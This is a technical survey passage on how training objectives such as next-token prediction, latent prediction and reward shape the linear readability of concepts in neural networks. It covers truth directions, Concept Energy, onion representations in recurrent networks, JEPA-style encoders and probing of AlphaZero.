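A board position directly affects the next move, but it is less obvious why tracking truth would help a network predict text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that true statements tend to appear near each other, as do false ones. For example, a claim that the Earth is flat becomes more likely after a claim that the moon landing was a hoax.

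They tested this with sequences of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A network that ignores this pattern has to give the correct second attribute a probability of about $\rho$ every time. If it can tell from the first pair which kind of sequence it is reading, it can be nearly certain in true sequences and spread its probability in false ones. With very many possible attributes, this lowers the average loss on the second attribute by

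$$H(\rho)=-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits. The saving is a full bit at $\rho=0.5$ but only 0.08 bits at $\rho=0.99$, the value in most of the experiments.

Even this small incentive led a one-layer transformer to linearly encode whether a sequence was true. Within 1,000 batches, the network had memorised the correct attribute of each subject and predicted it in true and false sequences alike. A linear probe could separate true from false sequences only after about 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, the network began to give the memorised attribute a lower probability in false sequences.

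The direction that separates true sequences from false ones depends on the transformer's normalisation layers, which the proofs about softmax leave out. The attention layer combines the attribute it has memorised for the subject with the negative of the attribute in the sequence. If the two match, they cancel. Otherwise, they leave a vector whose direction depends on the tokens. In a simplified version with two dimensions, a true sequence has the hidden state $(1,\ 0)$ and two false ones have $(1,\ 2)$ and $(1,\ -2)$. No linear probe can separate the true sequence from the false ones, because its point lies halfway between theirs. Normalisation layers rescale each hidden state to a standard length. Rescaling to length 1 leaves the true point at $(1,\ 0)$ and moves the false ones to about $(0.45,\ 0.89)$ and $(0.45,\ -0.89)$, so a linear probe can now separate them using the first entry.

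Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, without normalisation, their simplified model does not linearly separate true and false sequences at the first attribute. In the trained network, the truth direction appeared only after normalisation. Normalisation also lets the model use this information. True sequences have shorter vectors before normalisation, so rescaling enlarges their scores and makes the prediction more confident.

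The experiment also varied the data while keeping the loss fixed. At $\rho=0.999$ the truth direction appeared later, and at $\rho=1$, where the network never saw a false sequence, it did not appear. The simplified model, with fixed attention, does develop the direction at $\rho=1$, but a network that can also adjust its attention learns to ignore the first pair because that pair no longer helps predict the second.

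The evidence from real text is more limited. Small transformers trained on pairs of simple English sentences, where both were true or both were false, went through the same two phases. In Llama-3-8B, a linear probe separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. False sentences earlier in the context lowered the probability of a correct answer, by a factor of 4.55 in one comparison. Steering towards "true" tended to raise it again.

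To test whether false claims cluster, Ravfogel and colleagues counted event mentions in 2,913 news articles. Mentions labelled as certainly false occurred together about twice as often as expected by chance. This is only indirect evidence, because the label marks events described as not having happened, and a truthful article can include such descriptions.

In these experiments, "true" also means "most frequent for this subject in the training data", so a direction learned this way would classify a widely repeated error as true.

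### Concept Energy

Researchers can't set $\rho$ in large language models, but they can look at the gradients of the loss during training. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) introduced a measure called Concept Energy for this purpose. It compares the directions a linear probe uses for a concept with the directions in which changing the hidden state would most affect the next-token loss.

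Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at one position with respect to the hidden state there, and let the columns of $U$ be $r$ perpendicular unit vectors that span the probe's directions. The share of the squared gradient that falls within those directions, summed over many positions, is

$$\pi=\frac{\sum\lVert U^{\top}g\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert g\rVert^2}$$

A random set of $r$ directions in a $d$-dimensional hidden state would capture a share of $r/d$ on average. Wang and colleagues take the logarithm of the ratio and subtract the same quantity for a control probe trained on random labels:

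$$\text{Concept Energy}=\log_2\frac{\pi_{\text{real}}}{r/d}-\log_2\frac{\pi_{\text{control}}}{r/d}$$

For a concept with 15 directions in a hidden state of 1,024 dimensions, the random share is about 1.5%. If the real probe's directions capture 6% of the squared gradient and the control's capture 3%, those shares are about four times and twice the random share. The base-2 logarithms of these ratios are about 2 and 1, and their difference gives a Concept Energy of 1. This means the squared gradient is twice as concentrated on the concept's directions as on the control's.

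Wang and colleagues measured Concept Energy in two language models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, at 19 checkpoints between the first training step and step 143,000. The 12 concepts were five word statistics, such as token frequency; four features of syntax; and three features of meaning, such as whether a word names a person or a place. From step 64 onwards, Concept Energy was positive in 87% of measurements for the smaller model and 90% for the larger one.

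They compared when Concept Energy first clearly peaked with when the probe's selectivity, its lead over the control probe, rose most steeply. In the smaller model, the peak came first for 11 of the 12 concepts and coincided with the rise for the other. In the larger model, it came first for nine, coincided for two and came later for one. So for most concepts, the loss was already sensitive to the relevant directions before the concept became much easier to decode.

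Whether the pressure comes before decodability depends on how one dates it. About 45% of the layer-by-layer curves have more than one peak, and choosing the first favours an early date. Dated by its highest peak, Concept Energy came before decodability for eight concepts in the smaller model and seven in the larger. Dated by the point at which half of its positive total had accumulated, it came first for only four in each. The first burst of pressure tends to precede decodability, but for many concepts the pressure continues or returns later.

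The measure does not establish causation, since a gradient can be large along a direction for reasons unrelated to how that direction formed. Because it relies on linear probes, it cannot detect concepts that the network encodes nonlinearly. It also covers only the loss on the next token, not on later ones.

### Features that the next token does not need

In June 2026 a researcher published a small test of the strict rule that a transformer encodes a feature if and only if predicting the next token requires it. The researcher trained small transformers in seven domains and, for two of them, posted numerical predictions in a public repository before training. The researcher measured the gap in probe accuracy between a trained network and an untrained one. Under the rule, the gap should be at most 0.10 for a feature that isn't needed to predict the next token.

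Both predictions failed. In a maze, the next step depends on the current cell and the goal but not on the starting cell, but the gap for the starting cell was still 0.15, with accuracies of 0.20 and 0.05. In records of visits to a web server, the feature was a running count of large responses. Its gap was 0.29, or 0.22 after correcting for position in the sequence, which a probe could otherwise have used to estimate the count.

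This study mainly used nonlinear probes, so it shows that the networks encoded these features but not that they encoded them linearly. An accuracy of 0.20 also falls far short of showing a clear representation. The maze is the clearer of the two failures because the count may have been useful. A visitor who has downloaded many large files may be more likely to request another.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, propose an explanation for such results and test it with linear probes. They split the training gradient for a hidden state into three parts. The first comes from the loss on the immediate next token. The second, which they call pre-caching, comes from the loss on later tokens, whose predictions can use the hidden state through attention. The third, circuit sharing, arises because a transformer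 uses the same parameters at every position, so a feature that helps at one position tends to appear at others. For instance, the starting cell of a maze is also the current cell at the first step, where the network needs it.

In Othello, some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next. Linear probes read these squares less accurately than the ones that matter, and the gap widened in deeper layers. Rofin and colleagues retrained the network and added up the effect of each part of the gradient. They found that the part from the immediate next token contributed nothing measurable to the encoding of the irrelevant squares, while the two other parts did contribute. Probes can therefore recover the whole board even though each prediction depends on only some of it.

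They also trained small language models on children's stories while blocking all gradients from later tokens to earlier hidden states. The loss rose from 2.53 to 3.29, but linear probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about as well as before, so the next token alone was enough to make simple syntax linearly readable. A concept that matters only over several sentences may depend more on the other two routes, and Concept Energy would not measure their contribution.

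### Storage by magnitude

A network can also encode exactly the information its predictions require without encoding it linearly. The circle of months is a mild exception to linearity, and Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) report a stronger one in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and keep everything in a single hidden state, to repeat up to nine random tokens drawn from 30 symbols. While repeating them, each network received its previous output as its next input.

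The smallest networks stored every position in the same directions but at a different scale. A version with one dimension and two symbols shows how this works. Let "a" be $+1$ and "b" be $-1$, and multiply the second token by 0.4:

| Sequence | Hidden state |
|---|---|
| a, a | 1.4 |
| a, b | 0.6 |
| b, a | −0.6 |
| b, b | −1.4 |

The sign of the hidden state gives the first token. After producing that token, the network can subtract $+1$ or $-1$, and the sign of the remainder gives the second token. But no linear probe can recover the second token from the original hidden state, because the values for "a" and "b" alternate along the line. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

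They compared these networks with others whose task was to repeat the same sequences without receiving their own output as input. The table gives a linear probe's accuracy in recovering the stored sequence.

| Width of hidden state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network sees its own output | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Network does not see it | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

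At width 64, both kinds of network solved the task, with accuracies of 97% and 100%. On the networks that received their own output as input, a nonlinear probe scored 0.04, hardly better than the linear one, while a probe designed to peel off the layers reached 0.97. The usual check, running a nonlinear probe alongside a linear one, would have missed this code. The small width explains part of the result, since 30 symbols at each of nine positions call for 270 directions. But the networks that could not see their own output were no wider and still found a mostly linear solution. Feeding each output token back in, as language models do when they generate text, made the nonlinear solution possible.

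Onion representations suit a network that must retrieve its memories in a fixed order. A transformer has less use for them because it can look up the hidden states of earlier tokens instead of storing the whole sequence in a single one. Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers, but they note that large language models also have to represent far more features than they have dimensions.

Next-token prediction is therefore not sufficient for linear concepts. Under the same loss, a truth direction formed or failed to form depending on whether the data contained false statements, and storage was linear or layered depending on the network's width and its input. Transformers trained with this loss do reliably represent a concept linearly, in the form the prediction uses, when the concept helps predict a later token and the hidden state has enough capacity for it.

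## Experiments that change the objective

The experiments on Othello, truth and sequence copying kept the next-token loss fixed and varied the data or the network. A direct test of the loss would require training copies of one network on the same data with different objectives, then probing every copy for the same concepts. Of the studies that come closest, some change the loss but measure something other than readable concepts, and others probe for concepts but keep a token loss in every model.

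### Text encoders with different losses

Balestriero and LeCun trained a 12-layer text encoder with 33 million parameters on the captions of 29,000 Flickr photographs, each of which has five captions by different people. They kept the captions and the size of the encoder fixed and compared four kinds of training:

- latent prediction with fragments of different captions of the same photograph as positive pairs;
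- latent prediction with fragments of a single caption as positive pairs;
- next-token prediction on single captions;
- next-token prediction on two captions of the same photograph, joined into one text.

They then compared each text encoder with an image encoder trained without text. For each of 1,000 captioned photographs, they listed the image's ten nearest neighbours among the images and the caption's ten nearest neighbours among the captions, then calculated the share of neighbours the two lists had in common. For two unrelated encoders, this overlap would be about 1%.

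A larger version used texts about web images. Each image came with its original description and two more from a captioning model. The comparison with DINOv2 used 1,024 other captioned images. Scores are comparable within a column but not between the Flickr and web columns.

| Training | Flickr captions, 33M parameters | Web texts, 33M parameters | Web texts, 109M parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent prediction, several texts per image | 0.062 | 0.108 | 0.184 |
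| Latent prediction, one text | 0.047 | 0.053 | 0.088 |
| Next-token prediction, one text | 0.042 | 0.071 | 0.111 |
| Next-token prediction, joined captions | 0.043 | – | – |
| Untrained | 0.010 | – | – |

The best latent-prediction encoder, which averaged 0.184 over three training runs, also scored higher than much larger language models, including Qwen2.5-72B at 0.154. A fourth run, with twice the weight on the Gaussian constraint, reached only 0.121.

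Balestriero and LeCun report that latent prediction needs 42 times fewer training samples than next-token prediction. With 109 million parameters, latent prediction scored 0.109 after 21.6 million samples, and next-token prediction scored 0.111 after 900 million. Each latent-prediction sample contained three texts, so it used 14 times fewer tokens. The ratio is also inexact because the two runs used different learning rates and batch sizes, and because the next-token model was scored only at the end of its training and may have reached 0.109 earlier. The middle column of the table compares the objectives at an equal number of samples, although latent prediction with several texts per sample was trained on about three times as much text.

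Latent prediction has no general advantage in these results. With models trained on single texts, it did slightly better than next-token prediction on the Flickr captions and clearly worse on the web texts. Pairing captions also helped little by itself: next-token prediction gained only 0.001 from joined captions. The large gain appeared only when latent prediction was combined with paired captions. One possible reason is that a next-token model can predict most words of the second caption from the words just before them, whereas latent prediction has to match the two descriptions as wholes.

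Another experiment kept latent prediction fixed and varied the pairs. When the pairs were fragments of single texts, the score stayed between 0.054 and 0.057 as the number of web images grew from 0.4 million to 51 million. When the pairs were different texts about the same image, it rose from 0.090 to 0.115. Making the second kind of pair requires knowing which texts describe the same image, and ordinary text doesn't contain that information.

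The runs differed in reading direction as well as in loss. The next-token encoder processed text from left to right, while the latent-prediction encoders processed it in both directions. A masked-token run with the same bidirectional encoder would show how much this matters.

The scores measure agreement between two networks, not how readable their concepts are. Balestriero and LeCun also estimated how much the leading directions of the hidden state depend on the scene rather than on the wording of a particular caption. On a scale from 0 to 1, the result was 0.80 for latent prediction with several captions, 0.66 with one caption and 0.61 for next-token prediction. As they had predicted, these directions depended more on wording in the next-token encoder. They developed the latent-prediction method they tested and advocate it over next-token prediction for this purpose, so an independent replication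 would be valuable.

Boukhari (2026), in *Predict and Reconstruct*, did use linear probes, but made a smaller change to the objective. One encoder learned by masked prediction alone. A hybrid with the same architecture and the same Wikipedia text minimised

$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}$$

where the first loss is 1 minus the cosine between the predicted and actual hidden states of a concealed stretch of text. The results on frozen hidden states were close:

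| Task | Hybrid | Masked prediction only |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (accuracy, %) | 67.6 | 68.7 |
| Paraphrase (F1, %) | 63.1 | 59.8 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (accuracy, %) | 50.8 | 51.4 |
| Similarity of two sentences (rank correlation) | 0.281 | 0.283 |

The geometry changed more. Boukhari measured how widely the hidden states spread out with

$$\log\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-2\lVert u-v\rVert^2}\big]$$

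where $u$ and $v$ are the hidden states of two random sentences, rescaled to length 1. The measure is 0 if all sentences share one point and about −4 if they spread evenly over a sphere with many dimensions. On the sentiment data, the hybrid scored −0.16 and the masked encoder −0.05. If all pairs of sentences were equally far apart, these values would correspond to cosines of about 0.96 and 0.99. Both encoders therefore still crowded their sentences into a narrow cone.

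The hybrid also retained less information about individual words. Across five datasets, a probe for the most frequent word in a sentence was 5 to 9 percentage points less accurate on the hybrid than on the other encoder. Probes for meaning did about equally well on both, so a change in geometry does not necessarily make concepts easier or harder to decode.

The near tie is weak evidence because neither encoder had learned much. Guessing would give about 50% on sentiment and 33% on whether one sentence follows from another. The hybrid also kept the masked-token loss, so the experiment cannot show what latent prediction does alone. Finally, training adjusted $\lambda$, and gradient descent can lower the total loss by shifting weight to whichever loss is smaller, so the experiment did not control the balance between the two objectives.

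### Language models that also predict hidden states

Larger experiments have added latent prediction to language models. These models are all still trained with the next-token loss, and they write out tokens, unlike models that reason in their hidden states.

In Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, a small additional network predicts the next hidden state $h_{t+1}$ from the current one, $h_t$, and the next token $x_{t+1}$. Leaving out a term that compares the resulting token probabilities, the loss for one step is

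$$-\log p(x_{t+1}\mid h_t)+\lambda\,D\big(\mathrm{pred}(h_t,x_{t+1}),\,h_{t+1}\big)$$

where $D$ measures the distance between the predicted and actual hidden states.

Unlike the transformer, the additional network cannot look up earlier tokens, so it can succeed only if $h_t$ already contains whatever the next hidden state depends on. Teoh and colleagues proved that if both parts of the prediction are perfect, $h_t$ contains everything in the past that helps predict the rest of the text. The proof allows arbitrary functions for extracting this information, so it doesn't imply that a linear probe could extract it.

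One experiment tested the effect of adding latent prediction to next-token prediction, using 91 million random routes through Manhattan written as sequences of turns. Every model chose legal next turns 100% of the time. The effective rank, roughly the number of directions that carry the variation in the hidden states, was 160.1 with next-token prediction alone and 52.7 with latent prediction added.

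Most of this compression was possible without latent prediction. A model trained to predict several future tokens, using only token losses, had an effective rank of 57.7. After random detours, this model and the latent-prediction model both produced valid routes in 95% of cases, compared with 85% for next-token prediction. Effective rank measures how many directions a representation uses, but it doesn't identify what varies along them. A linear probe for map coordinates would have tested whether the more compact model represented the city more linearly.

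The closest evidence that changing the objective changes linear readability comes from models trained on short children's stories. Teoh and colleagues fitted linear probes to frozen hidden states to predict tokens up to 20 positions ahead. Probes on models trained with an added latent-prediction loss did best for distant tokens and matched probes on ordinary next-token models for the very next token. Both kinds of model learned from the same stories, so the added loss made information about later text easier to read linearly. However, the probes predicted tokens, and the result may not apply to concepts that correspond to no particular word.

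At 1.3 billion parameters, the benefits were small. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 58.8% with next-token prediction and between 58.8% and 59.2% with latent prediction. Latent prediction also made the models slightly worse at predicting the next token.

*Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduced a model called ConceptLM. Each of its "concepts" is the average of the hidden states of four consecutive tokens, not a human concept. The model approximates these averages with entries from learned codebooks. It predicts the next average and uses it to help predict the next tokens.

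One test removed parts of the loss while keeping the architecture fixed. A model with about 160 million parameters averaged 39.6% on nine tasks with the next-token loss alone, 39.5% with concept prediction added but without the loss that trains the codebooks, and 40.3% with the full loss. These differences are small, and task scores don't measure whether concepts such as truth or sentiment became more linear.

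The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 8.9 billion parameters trained with the same approach on 5.73 trillion tokens. The model matched the final training loss of OLMo-3-7B, a next-token model trained on the same data, after 51.3% of the tokens, but it also had more parameters and extra connections between its layers. Compared with a baseline with the same number of parameters, it reached nearly the same loss with 85% of the computation. The developers released checkpoints from throughout training, so other researchers could run the same concept probes on this model and OLMo-3-7B, although they would need to account for the difference in architecture.

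### How predictor width changes what an encoder keeps

I-JEPA, a latent-prediction method, hides regions of an image and uses a separate predictor network to predict their hidden states from the visible regions. Researchers discard the predictor after training, but *Shared Is Not Enough* (Kakati, 2026) showed that its size can change which features the encoder retains, even when the data and training method are the same.

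The comparison also included SimCLR and BYOL. SimCLR is contrastive, meaning it trains a network to give similar representations to two views of the same input and different representations to views of different inputs. BYOL trains one copy of a network to predict the output of a slowly changing second copy, without explicitly training it to separate different inputs.

The images came from a simulator of particles striking a block of lead, each leaving a spreading pattern of energy. Both views of a scene contained patterns with the same positions, energies and shapes but different random noise. After training, Kakati froze the encoders and tried to read the shape from them with probes of two sizes. The table gives the median scores for each size. A score of zero means the probe did no better than always guessing the median, and 0.665 would mean its median error was zero.

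| Encoder | Large probe | Small probe |
|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA, default predictor | 0.061 | 0.020 |
| I-JEPA, deeper predictor | 0.184 | 0.118 |
| I-JEPA, wider predictor | 0.233 | 0.154 |
| SimCLR | 0.153 | 0.078 |
| BYOL | 0.155 | 0.079 |
| Untrained | 0.310 | 0.074 |

With the default predictor, which is half as wide and half as deep as the encoder, I-JEPA did much worse than SimCLR and BYOL. When the predictor was as wide as the encoder, all six I-JEPA encoders did better than every SimCLR and BYOL encoder on the large probe. Testing only the default width would have led to the opposite conclusion about which objective keeps the shape readable.

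Training time also mattered. I-JEPA with the default predictor was ahead of SimCLR in every run between epochs 20 and 100 of 500, but it fell behind later.

Kakati suggests that a small predictor favours features that are easy to predict, at the expense of weakly expressed ones. Sharing the shape between the two views mattered less than one might expect. Giving the patterns new shapes in the second view raised the median score of the default I-JEPA encoders, but encoders trained only on patterns of one shape scored about as low as those trained on varied shapes.

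The large probe also recovered the shape better from untrained encoders than from any trained one in the table, and it scored 0.322 on the raw image. Training may have removed the information or only made it harder to extract. With the small probe, the wider predictor scored higher than the untrained encoders, whose scores were still rising when fitting ended. Both probes use attention and are not linear. The encoders had only 0.7 million parameters. The table omits two of the six BYOL runs because they collapsed.

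Earlier simulations by Klindt and colleagues found that a predictor made almost no difference, but two differences from this experiment could explain the contrast. In the simulations, the observations determined every factor exactly, and the Gaussian constraint forced the encoder to use all its dimensions. I-JEPA has no such constraint. It uses a slowly changing copy of the encoder to prevent collapse, but this doesn't stop the network from dropping a single factor that is hard to predict.

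### Latent prediction on random and purposeful data

Klindt and colleagues ran the cleanest tests of LeJEPA in simulations. They scrambled a set of factors with an invertible neural network and trained an encoder of the same design on pairs of views. The R² for linear recovery of the factors stayed above 0.999 up to 2,048 factors. It fell to 0.66 with 4,096 factors, but using 1,024 samples per training step instead of 256 brought it back to 0.999.

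Conditions favoured this success. The encoder had the right design to undo the scrambling, and a linear map from the scrambled observations already had an R² between 0.73 and 0.78. A contrastive loss did worse on the same data, with an R² of 0.57 for 128 factors, probably because its similarity scale was fixed at a setting that becomes too small as the number of dimensions grows.

A more demanding test used a simulated robot arm whose position was determined by two joint angles. The encoder had to compress each 64-by-64-pixel image into two numbers. In one condition, the joint angles were random Gaussian values with a chosen correlation between views. In the other, pairs of angles came from 10,000 recordings of a trained controller moving the arm towards targets. The loss, network and image rendering were the same in both conditions.

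| Training pairs | R², hidden state from angles | R², shoulder from hidden state | R², wrist from hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, correlation 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 (both joints) | 0.95 (both joints) |
| Goal-directed, 1 frame apart | −0.39 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| Goal-directed, 8 frames apart | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Goal-directed, 64 frames apart | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

A negative R² means the prediction was worse than always guessing the average. Frames one step apart are nearly identical, so even a distorted representation has a low loss. At the best spacing, the angles explained half of the variation in the hidden state, while a linear probe could still recover each angle with an R² of about 0.8. The probe scores fell much less, and they are more relevant for someone who only wants to read the angles.

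Klindt and colleagues attribute the fall to several departures from the theorem's assumptions. The controller mostly kept the wrist near two extreme positions, and the shoulder stayed correlated for longer than the wrist. About 14% of the recorded shoulder angles were also more than half a turn from zero. Angles a full turn apart produce the same image, so no encoder could distinguish them. The test images used random Gaussian angles in both conditions, which further disadvantaged the encoders trained on recordings.

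The experiment changed the data but not the objective, so it cannot show that linear recovery would have been better under next-token prediction. It does show that linear recovery can fail under latent prediction when behaviour is purposeful. Such data is common in practice because robots and people seldom move at random.

Natural images have no complete list of underlying factors, so Klindt and colleagues used ImageNet-X, a set of photographs that people had labelled with properties such as pose, pattern, colour and background. They compared three methods using the same architecture, images and training schedule. Linear probes for the nine properties with enough examples had the following average accuracies, where guessing gives 0.5.

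| Encoder | Mean accuracy | Most common property, "class" | Pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA | 0.677 | 0.865 | 0.605 |
| iBOT | 0.628 | 0.741 | 0.583 |
| DINO | 0.589 | 0.666 | 0.559 |
| Untrained | 0.545 | 0.620 | 0.530 |
| Raw pixels | 0.533 | 0.585 | 0.516 |

LeJEPA scored higher than the two other trained methods on eight of the nine properties. Its average was also higher than those of DINOv2 (0.656) and DINOv3 (0.645), which were trained on far more images. But the comparison favoured LeJEPA, because its probes used the 64 numbers that the training loss applied to, while the probes on DINO and iBOT used only the 64 directions of greatest variance out of 768. Those probes would have missed a property encoded along a direction with little variance.

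For each encoder, nonlinear probes were only 0.01–0.03 more accurate than linear ones. So under each objective, a linear probe could recover most of the information about these properties that a nonlinear probe could, however much that was. Noise in the human annotations may have limited the accuracy of both.

### Features that matter for action but not for prediction

Latent prediction doesn't train a model to keep a feature that doesn't help predict one view from another, even if the feature is important for choosing an action. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, tested this by independently varying how predictable a feature was over time and whether good control depended on it.

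In the critical case, control depended on an unpredictable feature from outside the system. Models were trained with four latent-prediction objectives that used no reward, some of which took actions into account. For all four, a linear probe recovered the feature with an accuracy of about 0.51, close to guessing. The feature was missing even though the representations had not collapsed and still varied along about 40 dimensions.

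Adding reward to the objective raised the probe's accuracy to 1.00 and preserved only the features that mattered for control. Training a network to reproduce its input (reconstruction) also preserved the probed feature, along with every irrelevant one. The environment was built to isolate this failure, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how often the failure occurs elsewhere. Kakati reports that, in the same study, a feature that stayed constant across the pair remained readable.

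Next-token prediction probably falls between latent prediction and reconstruction. The model has to predict the text itself, so representing a feature can lower the loss even if the feature couldn't be predicted from earlier text, but only if it affects the wording of later text.

### Missing comparisons

None of these studies trained the same network on ordinary text separately with next-token, masked and latent prediction, then probed each version for the same human concepts. Balestriero and LeCun already have most of what this test needs, because they trained encoders on the same texts with different losses. Linear probes on those frozen encoders, with untrained copies and a masked-token run for comparison, would directly measure how linearly readable the concepts are.

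An even narrower experiment could change only which token the model predicts. Researchers could train the same left-to-right transformer on the same text, with the same softmax and log loss, to predict the next token in one run and the token after that in another. If truth or sentiment were much less linear in the second run, predicting the next token in particular would matter.

The image and robot experiments used shapes, angles and visible properties, and the text experiments used sentiment, paraphrase and word identity. None compared directions for honesty or harm across objectives, or tested whether steering along the same concept direction works equally well after each kind of training.

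Finally, the robot-arm experiment varied the data but used only one objective. Training a next-token model on the same random and goal-directed movements, with the joint angles rendered as sequences of image tokens, would show whether goal-directed data also make the angles harder to read under next-token prediction.

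## Networks trained on reward without text

Agents that learn from reward usually choose actions much as a language model chooses tokens, by applying a softmax to linear scores, with an action vector $w_a$ in place of each unembedding vector. Such a network therefore has a linear readout even if it has never processed text. But the reward measures only success, which in a game may depend on few of the distinctions that people draw.

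### What reward does to the last hidden state

In policy-gradient training, the agent tries an action $a$ in a state $s$ and compares the total reward that follows with the average it earns from that state. The difference is the advantage $A$. Training then raises $A\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which makes better-than-average actions more likely and worse ones less likely. The gradient with respect to the last hidden state is

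$$A\Big(w_a-\sum_b\pi(b\mid s)\,w_b\Big)$$

This is the advantage times the gap between the chosen action's vector and the average action vector.

Suppose an agent can go left, go right or jump, with action vectors $(1,0,0)$, $(-1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. Its hidden state is $(0,0,1)$, where the 1 means the background is blue. All three scores are zero, so each action has a probability of 1/3, and the average action vector is $(0,\ 0.33,\ 0)$. Going left earns 1.5 and the other actions earn nothing, so the average reward is 0.5.

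| Action tried | Advantage | Action vector minus average | Push on the hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 1.0 | (1, −0.33, 0) | (1, −0.33, 0) |
| right | −0.5 | (−1, −0.33, 0) | (0.5, 0.17, 0) |
| jump | −0.5 | (0, 0.67, 0) | (0, −0.33, 0) |

The average push is $(0.5,\ -0.17,\ 0)$, which raises the score for "left" and lowers the other two. The third number is zero because every action vector has a zero there. Training also changes the action vectors, but on average it gives them a background component only if the background's colour helps predict which action is rewarded.

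If $A$ is 1 and the action is the token that came next in the text, the same formula gives the step that next-token training takes. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitate Optimal Policy*, describe policy-gradient training as cross-entropy weighted by the value of the action. The two objectives differ in where the target comes from and in how many alternatives there are. The number of alternatives matters because three actions can push the hidden state in only two independent directions.

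Zhou and colleagues also found a case in which this pressure removed everything except the choice of action. They trained an agent in a small grid world with 12 states and four moves. Each move was best equally often, and the agent visited all states equally often. The last hidden states for situations with the same best move converged to a single point, and the four action vectors spread as far apart as possible, with a cosine of −1/3 between any two. Zhou and colleagues also saw this "action collapse" in a car-racing game, but not in the video games Breakout and Pong, where the action vectors never became evenly spaced. They attribute the difference to incomplete exploration and to some actions being best more often than others, so full collapse may be rare in practice.

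The formula describes only the last layer. Earlier layers have to compute which action is best, and that computation may need concepts that have no direction in the final readout.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested whether it represents concepts that human chess players use. Many of these concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose evaluation function scores features such as material, mobility and king safety. The researchers added 116 concepts of their own, including forks and pins.

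AlphaZero learns only partly from reward. A tree search explores possible continuations from each position, and the network learns by cross-entropy to reproduce the search's probability for each move. It also learns to predict the result of the game. Like a language model, AlphaZero uses a softmax and a log loss, but it has no human text, and its only outside information is the rules and who won. Its output covers 4,672 possible moves, far more than in most games used to study reinforcement learning.

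McGrath and colleagues trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games. Each of the network's 20 main layers produces 16,384 numbers, so they penalised the probes for using many of them. For comparison, they ran the same probes on the raw board input and on random targets. They also repeated the measurements throughout training, so the early results show how well the probes score on a barely trained network of the same width.

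Many concepts were easier to read from the network than from the board. The probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation did very poorly early in training, but after 64,000 training steps it had an R² above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards. The probe for whether the opponent threatens checkmate became more accurate through the layers of the network. A second training run gave similar results.

McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all 12 of these where the estimate was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. The evaluation function that produces the score doesn't need to account for such captures because Stockfish's search resolves them separately. The direction that best matched the human-designed score therefore also contained information that the score leaves out.

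The probes did poorly on other concepts, including several features of pawn structure, and for a few they scored close to zero in every layer. This may reflect the penalty as much as the network, since there are usually more pawns than other pieces and a probe needs more weights to cover them. For threats, the difference in piece counts, and material imbalance, accuracy in well-trained networks peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply. The later layers had either discarded this information or encoded it nonlinearly, as expected if the network needs these concepts to evaluate a position but not to express its choice of move. Language models also tend to have their clearest linear structure in the middle layers, so a decline in later layers isn't specific to training on reward.

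In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied an AlphaZero agent for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They probed for nine patterns that players learn, such as the "bridge", a pair of pieces that the opponent cannot separate. As a control, they rearranged all the cells of the board by a fixed rule, which kept all the information but destroyed the patterns. Linear probes did better on the real boards than on the rearranged ones. Patterns that could win the game at once were clearest in the final layers, while those that mattered only later in the game were clearest in the middle layers.

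A dead cell is an empty cell that cannot affect the result, whoever fills it. People learn to recognise dead cells so as not to waste moves. Probes read dead cells less accurately than most other patterns in AlphaZero, and in about 25% of the tests the fully trained agent still played moves that could not affect the result. Lovering and colleagues suggest that both findings arise because AlphaZero is not penalised for a wasted move if it wins anyway. If they are right, training on reward can leave a concept poorly encoded even when it is simple and useful to people.

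### Concepts without human names

Probes with human labels can find only concepts that people already have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for others in AlphaZero's chess network. For a given position, they compared the line of play that the search preferred with inferior lines it had rejected. They then looked for the vector $v$ with the smallest total weight that satisfies

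$$v\cdot z^+_t\ \ge\ v\cdot z^-_t\quad\text{at every step } t$$

where $z^+_t$ and $z^-_t$ are hidden states along the preferred and the rejected line. Such a vector represents something that the preferred plan increases, and reversing the inequality finds something that it avoids.

Schut and colleagues kept each of these vectors only if training an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified it improved that version's moves in new positions of the same kind. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because hidden states from human games could reconstruct those vectors about as well as hidden states from AlphaZero's own games.

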